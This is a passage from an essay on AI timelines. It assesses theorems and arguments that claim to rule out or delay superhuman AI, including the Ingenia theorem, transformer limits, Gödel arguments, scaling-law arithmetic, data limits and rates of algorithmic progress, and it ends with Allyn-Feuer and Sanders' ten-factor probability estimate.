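The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the intractability of this problem from a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which states that learning efficient programs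 is NP-hard under randomized reductions. The intractability therefore depends on the standard but unproved conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomized ones.

Now suppose that some fast method did solve AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and run the method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
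3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
4. If that program beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts its intractability, so the fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that human-level AI is not an inevitable result of present methods, and that existing systems seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough. They also apply the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that engineers can't avoid the difficulty by building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would be intractable.

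### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy's main objection is that *D* changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* describes what humans do. In the proof, the learning method has to work on any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even one unrelated to human behavior. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. Computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is one of the unlearnable cases.

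Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet," a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the proof seems to show that no computer can learn to label the photographs, although computers learned to do so years ago. It would also seem to show that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-hard family. The general satisfiability problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions, is NP-hard. But if each condition involves only two variables, an algorithm can solve the problem quickly.

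The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and an online post by van Rooij both suggest that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little, since it still allows distributions full of strings that no human would produce. For the same reason, the theorem isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, but having to cope with every distribution may make it much harder.

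Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms whose outputs nobody can learn to predict, such as encryption with a secret random key. But a learner that fails to predict those outputs does no worse than another human would. People also usually write down intermediate steps when they carry out complicated algorithms, and a learner could study those steps too. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behavior and a proof that no inductive bias makes it learnable. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, not that it is learnable. Van Rooij and some of the same co-authors have since repeated their conclusion, still relying on the 2024 proof.

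Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive, and the theorem's low standard of success gives another reason to doubt the conclusion. If the theorem applied to human behavior, no practical system could give human-like responses even slightly more often than chance. A random string of 200 characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, while a chatbot's reply usually is. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that very simple situations might be exceptions, but a one-page question takes more than 20,000 bits to write down, so *n* is not small.

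Children are a further problem for the conclusion, because they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Evolution may have given them a suitable inductive bias, but the theorem is supposed to cover every method, including one that starts with the same bias.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Other theorems concern the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one token. The calculations within a layer happen in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the transformer can perform in one pass, however long the input is.

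In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a serious limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the precision of its arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the input, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which are those that circuits of fixed depth can solve with simple counting gates. If a widely believed conjecture is true, one problem outside this class is working out where each of five cups ends up after a list of swaps. No such transformer could then do this in one pass for lists of every length.

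A person would solve the puzzle by writing down the order of the cups after each swap, and a language model can do the same. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains if it writes intermediate tokens before answering:

| Intermediate steps, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | slightly more |
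| About *n* | anything that needs only a fixed number of remembered states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | every problem solvable in polynomial time |

Tools further extend what a model can compute. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model connected to an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, and so carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Most current systems write out intermediate steps and can run programs. The limits on a single pass would restrict superhuman AI only if it had to answer every question without intermediate steps or tools, which human experts don't do either.

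The results with intermediate steps show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a model will avoid mistakes. A model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps correctly. Long tasks are therefore limited more by reliability and the ability to check the work than by what the architecture can express.

### The Gödel argument

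The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G*(*F*) that amounts to "this sentence can't be proved in *F*." If *F* proved *G*(*F*), *F* would be inconsistent. So *F* can't prove *G*(*F*), which means *G*(*F*) is true.

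Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that every machine is equivalent to some formal system, so for every machine there is a truth that it can't produce but a human can see. A better machine can prove that truth, but there is then another that it can't. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

The bridging premise is that humans can see that *G*(*F*) is true when *F* is the system that describes their own reasoning. This requires knowing that *F* is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that *F* can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*(*F*) is true" but can't prove that *F* is consistent. If human reasoning follows a system as complicated as the brain, there is no reason to think that humans could see its consistency either, so they would be in the same position as the machine.

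People are also not reliably consistent. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a restatement of the argument, assumes an ideal human who never endorses a false statement of a certain basic kind. Real mathematicians make such mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years on a formal foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a subtler version in 1994. Suppose I know that I am the system *F* and that my reasoning is sound. Then I can tell that *F* together with the statement "I am *F*" is sound, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But I am now the larger system, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that human reasoning isn't computable.

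Chalmers took this version much more seriously than Lucas's, but traced the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty that it is consistent, not to the assumption that it is a computer. Suppose a reasoner, computable or not, is certain that it is consistent and considers the sentence "I don't believe this sentence." It can work out that believing the sentence would make it inconsistent, so it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so the reasoner now believes it and has contradicted itself. Shapiro objects instead, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, that Penrose seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make the premises inconsistent from the start.

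Versions of the argument still appear. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms for biologically loyal AI* grants that a computer can check a proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, which is unprovable in some weaker formal systems, but denies that present computers could construct one. They could in principle, because a program that tried every possible proof in ordinary set theory would eventually reach a correct one. AI models now find difficult proofs by much faster methods.

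Even if Lucas's argument were right, it wouldn't rule out superhuman AI. Lucas wanted to show that minds are different from machines, not that minds are superior. He accepted that a machine might do far better than a human mind in nearly all respects, and he called the question it couldn't answer "rather niggling, even trivial." A machine that failed only to recognize its own Gödel sentence could still be superhuman.

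### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument of their 2022 book. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. The human mind, in their view, comes from a complex system that keeps changing, depends on its context and never reaches equilibrium. They believe that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system, and conclude that no computer, however fast, will reproduce human intelligence.

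The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth over all possible games grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a gain and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical player has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left.

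Machine learning relies on the assumption that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life isn't ergodic, so a model can do well on every past test and still fail in the future. They are right that past success doesn't guarantee future success, but to show that AI is impossible they need the much stronger claim that a machine without this guarantee must fail. By their own account, the human brain responds well to non-ergodic events "without any preparation." They also hold that the mind is entirely physical. So at least one physical system copes without a complete model of its surroundings, and they would have to show that no machine could do the same.

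Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, responded to the original book. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, finds several gaps:

- The book shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with present mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no *known* type of model fits complex systems, which leaves open the types that nobody has discovered.
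- They assume that a machine must emulate the brain in detail. Most AI researchers want a system that does what intelligence does, by whatever means.
- They require near-perfect prediction. A self-driving car doesn't need mathematically proven safety to be safer than a human driver.
- An authority they cite on complex systems rejects the view that such systems are beyond understanding and describes them as algorithmic.

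In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith clarify that they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They think nobody could ever obtain these for a brain, which has about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. That is probably true, but developers didn't need equations for the brain to build language models, which Landgrebe and Smith describe as partial models of a complex system. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment. But the simulation wouldn't need to, because it could react to events as they happened, as the original brain does.

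Landgrebe and Smith also discuss benchmarks at length, partly to answer people who cite rising scores against them. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used programming test that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. This is good evidence that the scores were unreliable, but the errors didn't always favor the models, since some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove AI impossible.

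These arguments do lead to one testable prediction, that machines will fail on new material because they can't cope with sequences absent from their training. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 count against it, since no model can have copied a proof that didn't yet exist.

Their remaining argument depends on the belief that humans will never create the mathematics needed to model complex systems as a whole. That might be true, but they offer no theorem that implies it, and it matters only if superhuman AI requires such a model.

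A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that some undiscovered principle of this kind rules out superhuman AI on every machine people could build should lower the probability of superhuman AI by a twentieth for every date. Much larger reductions would need a proof about human-level intelligence itself, and none of these arguments contains one. The failure of the proofs doesn't show that superhuman AI is coming, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable.

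## Diminishing returns, missing ideas and slow progress

No known theorem rules out superhuman AI, but it could still arrive very late if progress becomes slow or expensive enough. Skeptics who expect this usually rely on measurements. They point out that each improvement takes far more computation than the last, that developers are using up the supply of text, that present methods can't do some things people do easily, and that research tends to get harder as a field matures.

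### The arithmetic of a power law

Developers predict how good a large model will be by training smaller ones, plotting their errors against the computation used, and extending the curve. The resulting scaling law often has the form

*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* is the training computation and *A* and α are constants. For a language model, *L* is the *loss*, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate. Take the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Even a perfect predictor couldn't always know which word a person will write next, so part of the loss, *L*<sub>∞</sub>, is irreducible. The rest, *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>, is the reducible error.

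Multiplying the computation by *m* multiplies the reducible error by *m*<sup>−α</sup>, so halving that error takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as much computation. If α is 0.05, that is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million times as much. Halving the error again takes about a million times more.

If a training run costs $100 million, a run a million times larger costs $100 trillion, roughly the world's output for a year. If computation per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, the larger run would take 34 years to fall to $100 million. These figures depend heavily on the exponent, though. At 0.1, a halving takes about a thousand times the computation, and at 0.3 only ten times.

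The formula also describes loss, which matters only as a sign of what a model can do. Two recent disclosures show that loss and ability are only loosely connected. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

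The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

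The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was clearly less capable than o3, even though its loss was clearly lower.

Small changes in loss can also matter more than they appear to. When loss falls from 0.904 to 0.761, the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 40% to 47%. Over 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the true text about 10<sup>62</sup> times as much probability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI linked a loss of about 0.76 to its first groundbreaking results in mathematics. No scaling law predicted that those results would come at that loss.

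Reinforcement learning probably has diminishing returns too, as a skeptic can fairly argue, but researchers would have to measure them on tasks rather than infer them from the exponent for loss.

### Thompson's projections

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to forecast a computational limit from task results. It starts with a theoretical argument that computation grows at least as the fourth power of performance. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. The computation needed for training is proportional to parameters times data, so it grows at least as the square of the data. Statistical error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data and at least 16 times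 the computation.

The results in practice looked much worse than that. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on five tasks, along with other benchmark results. Few papers reported how many operations a model used, so for most tasks the team estimated a "hardware burden" by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. They fitted a power law to each task. For image classification on ImageNet, computation grew as the ninth power of performance when measured in operations per pass through the network, and as about the 14th power when measured by hardware burden.

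They extended the curves to lower error rates and converted the computation into dollars at 2020 prices:

| Task and benchmark | Fitted power | Error in 2020 | Target | Projected training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ImageNet | about 14 | 11.5% | 5% | $10<sup>11</sup> |
| Object detection, MS COCO | about 50 | 46.7% | 30% | $10<sup>15</sup> |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 7.7 | 4.6% | 2% | $10<sup>7</sup> |
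| Recognizing names in text, CoNLL 2003 | about 50 | 6.5% | 2% | $10<sup>35</sup> |
| English–French translation, WMT 2014 | about 50 | 54.4% | 30% | $10<sup>15</sup> |

Cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3<sup>14</sup> is about 100,000, which raises a training cost from $1 million to $100 billion. Exponential curves fitted the data about equally well and gave far higher costs, such as $10<sup>19</sup> for the same target.

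Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that deep learning would soon run into its computational limits unless researchers made it dramatically more efficient or switched to other methods.

The projections overestimated costs where progress continued. By 2023 an object detector called Co-DETR, with about 300 million parameters, had reduced the MS COCO error to 34%. The fitted curve implies that this result would cost trillions of dollars, far more than anyone has spent on a detector. On ImageNet, the best published error had fallen to about 9% by 2022, still above the 5% target, and researchers then largely moved on to other tests. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels make the last few percentage points hard to interpret.

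Part of the problem was that hardware burden is a rough measure of computation, and errors in the horizontal variable make a fitted line too flat. Thompson and colleagues inverted the slope to get the power, so the flatter line gave a power that was too high. A power of 50 probably shows that computation explained little of the difference between those systems.

The larger problem was that the curves mostly held methods fixed. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend for ImageNet, they found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years. They were right to warn that deep learning needed to become much more efficient, and it later did. Developers also kept spending on computation. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to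 train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that the highest estimate so far is 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether training data will run out

A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so under this rule a run of *C* FLOP should use about √(3.3 × *C*) tokens. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, needs about 800 trillion.

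Epoch AI estimates that there are around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. By the rule above, that is enough for a run of about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, some 30 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the largest runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year, they will reach that size around the start of 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* points out that mixtures of experts need more tokens per active parameter. If the ratio tripled from 20 to 60, a run of about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would use up the stock, and the date would move up to the spring of 2028. This is a serious argument, but it concerns only one way of improving models.

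Developers can get around a shortage of training text by reusing the same text a few times, with little loss, or by having models write new material. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times while a program checks the answers. The supply of practice then depends on computation and on people's ability to design good problems. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such practice environments. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in code and formal proofs. Practice data for running a company or judging a novel is much harder to produce, and superhuman AI would have to be good at such things too.

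There is no sign yet that pretraining has exhausted its data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reached their lowest pretraining losses to date in 2026. The data argument supports some delay after about 2028, especially in fields where success is hard to check, but not a very low probability of superhuman AI, which would require every substitute for human text to fail as well.

### Whether something essential is missing

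Other skeptics think current methods lack a necessary ingredient and so can't produce superhuman AI, however much data or computation they use. The most common candidate is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the model can read notes about yesterday's work but doesn't learn from doing the work as a new employee would.

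The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that training a system to imitate people can't make it a real continual learner. Imitation teaches a model what people say and do after they have learned something, not the process by which they learned it. Byrnes also doubts that later training stages can supply that process, but presents this as a belief rather than as part of the argument.

Learning from few examples is another candidate for a missing idea. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while a model trained on 18 trillion tokens has seen tens of thousands of times as much text. A developer can train a model once and then copy it, so this inefficiency doesn't prevent a model from knowing a great deal. It would matter much more for learning at work, because an assistant that needs 500 corrections where a person needs five is not much use in a job that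 changes every month.

The usual reply to Byrnes is that current models don't learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to its own successes and failures, and could in principle continue after release. A company that releases a better model every few months has little commercial reason to let the old one keep learning, especially since each customer would need a separate copy. But reinforcement learning as developers now practice it takes enormous numbers of attempts, so this reply doesn't show that the same methods would work for an assistant with one employer and a few examples to learn from.

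Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants for the sake of argument that AI may need a new paradigm. AI companies now concentrate on scaling because it works. If it stopped working, they could all redirect their researchers and computers to finding whatever was missing, and Alexander expects they would find it if it exists. The need for a new idea is therefore a much weaker reason to expect a long delay than skeptics suppose.

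OpenAI's recent history fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that its models' losses barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training stages and reasoning models. An important new method took over while the old one was giving little. But one such case isn't much evidence about how long the next would take. Researchers have wanted for decades to build machines that learn as efficiently as people, and more money doesn't guarantee an insight by a given date.

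The mathematical proofs of 2026 also show that models can do some extremely demanding work with frozen weights. This leaves fewer tasks for which continual learning could be essential, but it could still be essential for long jobs in unfamiliar surroundings.

This argument gives reason to expect superhuman AI after a given date only if an essential ingredient is missing and nobody finds it in time. A forecaster can put rough numbers on both conditions. Someone who is 70% sure that an ingredient is missing, and gives even odds that finding it would then take more than ten years, should lower their probability of superhuman AI within ten years by 35%. Lowering it to a few percent on these grounds alone would require near certainty about both conditions.

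### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even if no single ingredient is missing, each improvement may take more research than the one before. The best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving over those decades because companies kept hiring researchers, so the finding supports a forecast of slow progress only if research effort stops growing.

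Economists summarize the returns to research with a ratio, *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes it as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If software becomes four times as efficient while inputs double, *r* is 2, because four is two doublings. When *r* is below 1, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research, unless the number of computers kept growing. When *r* is above 1, progress would speed up.

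AI research needs computers for experiments as well as researchers, so a shortage of computers could waste the efforts of extra researchers. The testing organization METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) infers from the evidence there that extra AI labor has roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of computation. This counts against the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but Davidson still finds it plausible that shortages will slow research later.

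So the returns to AI research may well be falling in the sense that Bloom and colleagues describe. But a forecast depends on the resulting rate of progress, which people have tried to measure directly.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated its rate in two stages.

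They first put models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave each model a capability number. GPT-4's was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

They then separated the contribution of computation from that of algorithms, using the formula

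capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*.

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since Meta trained each family with one recipe. The average was 0.168. They could then calculate *b* for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The annual gain in efficiency is therefore

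e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

A developer could reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the computation.

The uncertainty is large, and most of it comes from *k*. The two older Llama families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. Ho and colleagues get about ninefold a year when they track the most efficient models instead of the most capable. Another analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher figure. A commenter there objects that the result depends on starting points such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later models easily beat because the developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

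Sixfold is still twice the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues assumed. At the sixfold rate, effective compute would rise a thousandfold in under four years even with no growth in hardware. It would take more than six years at the threefold rate and nine at the rate that Thompson and colleagues found for ImageNet.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that software has been at least this important lately. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which is less than ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would have contributed a factor of about 700 between March 2023 and November 2026.

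The word "most" in Anthropic's statement may leave out the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic hasn't published how much each technique contributed. The statement is good evidence that raw training computation is a poor guide to capability, but it doesn't give a rate of progress.

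### Whether the gains depend on growing computation

If algorithms improve only because computation grows, then a hardware shortage would stop both. This could happen in two ways.

Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows with scale. Comparing the two at today's scale shows an enormous gain, but much of it would not have existed at the scale of 2017. Ho and colleagues assume that gains don't depend on scale, and say they had too little data to test this.

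Davidson uses invented numbers to show how much the assumption matters. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. Suppose the company also trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match it. With computation held constant, the gain is 2.5-fold. The two figures are close because computation only tripled. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over short intervals like this one, in which case the bias is small. Only the companies can confirm this, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

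Research also uses computation that isn't counted in a finished model's total. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year even though most of its training runs stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. So the sixfold rate comes from a period in which experiments could grow quickly, and nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve without that growth. A freeze in hardware would probably slow algorithmic progress substantially, but it would be hard to justify assuming that progress would stop.

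### What a real slowdown would look like

Progress measured by broad indexes has recently sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining losses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

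The second change may not last. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz reports a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI's test set is small. Anthropic's released models show nothing so abrupt. By the losses in 机器之心, they improved by about 0.027 a year from March 2023 to June 2024, and at a similar pace from April 2026 until Claude Fable 5.2, the best of them, came out that fall. (The companies use different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.)

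A single company's progress can also give a misleading picture of the whole field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one roughly twofold speedup, about a year apart, probably when each began large-scale reinforcement learning. On this reading, both speedups came from the same improvement in method, which the companies adopted at different times, so they give no reason to expect another doubling every year.

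These disputes suggest what a forecaster should require before accepting that progress has slowed:

- **A broad measure.** Single benchmarks flatten when models approach a perfect score, and OpenAI's loss was almost flat for years while its models improved greatly.
- **A long enough record.** When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A search for slowdowns would face the same problem.
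- **Several developers.** One company's failed training run or change of strategy says little about limits.
- **Continued effort.** Anthropic has chosen to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks for safety reasons. A deliberate pause would flatten the curve without showing that anything had become harder.

Public releases can stall while progress continues in unreleased models. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's best released model a capability index of 179.4, compared with 186.3 for an internal model from November.

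A forecaster can set a threshold in advance. On the same index, Anthropic's released models went from 140.5 in February 2025 to 179.4 in the fall of 2026, more than 20 points a year. If the best models from several companies gained fewer than 10 points over the next year while research spending kept rising, that would be substantial evidence of diminishing returns. It would be even stronger evidence if the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability stopped falling, because software could then no longer make up for a shortage of chips. Neither had happened by December 2026.

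## Multiplying the obstacles into one probability

No single obstacle justifies a very low probability of superhuman AI. Several together might, because AI would have to get past every one. With five independent obstacles and a 50% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all five is about 3%.

To estimate the probability of transformative AGI by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that would have to happen by then, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten figures together. The result was 0.4%. They had expected something below 10%, but were surprised that the figure was so small.

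### The ten factors

| Factor | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | AI was still unreliable, and nobody knew exactly what was missing |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | people learn many skills over decades, one attempt after another |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | computers are far less cost-efficient than brains |
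| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | the world might need 40 million new ones a year |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | factories and power stations take years to build |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | governments may act as jobs and security come under threat |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | an expensive superintelligence might warn people to stop |
| No derailment by war | 70% | a 40% chance of severe war, with a 75% chance that it causes enough delay |
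| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | a 5% risk from natural pandemics and 5% from engineered ones |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | a 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause enough delay |

The first five factors are technical and multiply to about 1.1%. The other five are social, covering politics, economics and accidents, and multiply to about 38%. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from technical limits, which reduce the probability by a factor of 94, compared with less than three for the social factors.

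The learning factor is the least familiar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an AI chef would need at least as long as a human chef to bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each. If AGI had to learn every job this way, a system invented shortly before 2043 might not be able to work as a chemist or lawyer until about 2073. They suggest getting around this with realistic simulations of the work, huge collections of recordings of people doing it, or many copies that practice in parallel and share what they learn.

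This factor matters only because of the deadline, and the forecast as a whole also depends heavily on that date. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeat the exercise for 2100, they drop this factor and raise the others, which brings the total to 41%. The technical factors alone multiply to 57%, up from 1.1%.

### How they estimated running costs, chips and power

The lowest factor, at 16%, combines guesses about how much computation AGI needs and how cheap computation will become. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's figure and at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. They assumed an H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour. At those rates, running a system that matched the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

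They didn't assume that AGI must do as much computation as a brain. They spread their probability evenly over ten possible requirements, from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s or less to 10<sup>25</sup> or more, and gave each 10%. They expected computation per dollar to improve by one or two orders of magnitude, because it had been growing by about 27% a year and chip makers themselves expected slower progress. For each level of improvement, only the smallest requirements would be cheap enough:

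| Improvement in computation per dollar | Probability | Largest affordable requirement | Probability that AGI needs no more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | none of the ten | 0% | 0% |
| 10-fold | 50% | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s | 10% | 5% |
| 100-fold | 40% | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000-fold | 6% | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000-fold or more | 2% | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 40% | 0.8% |

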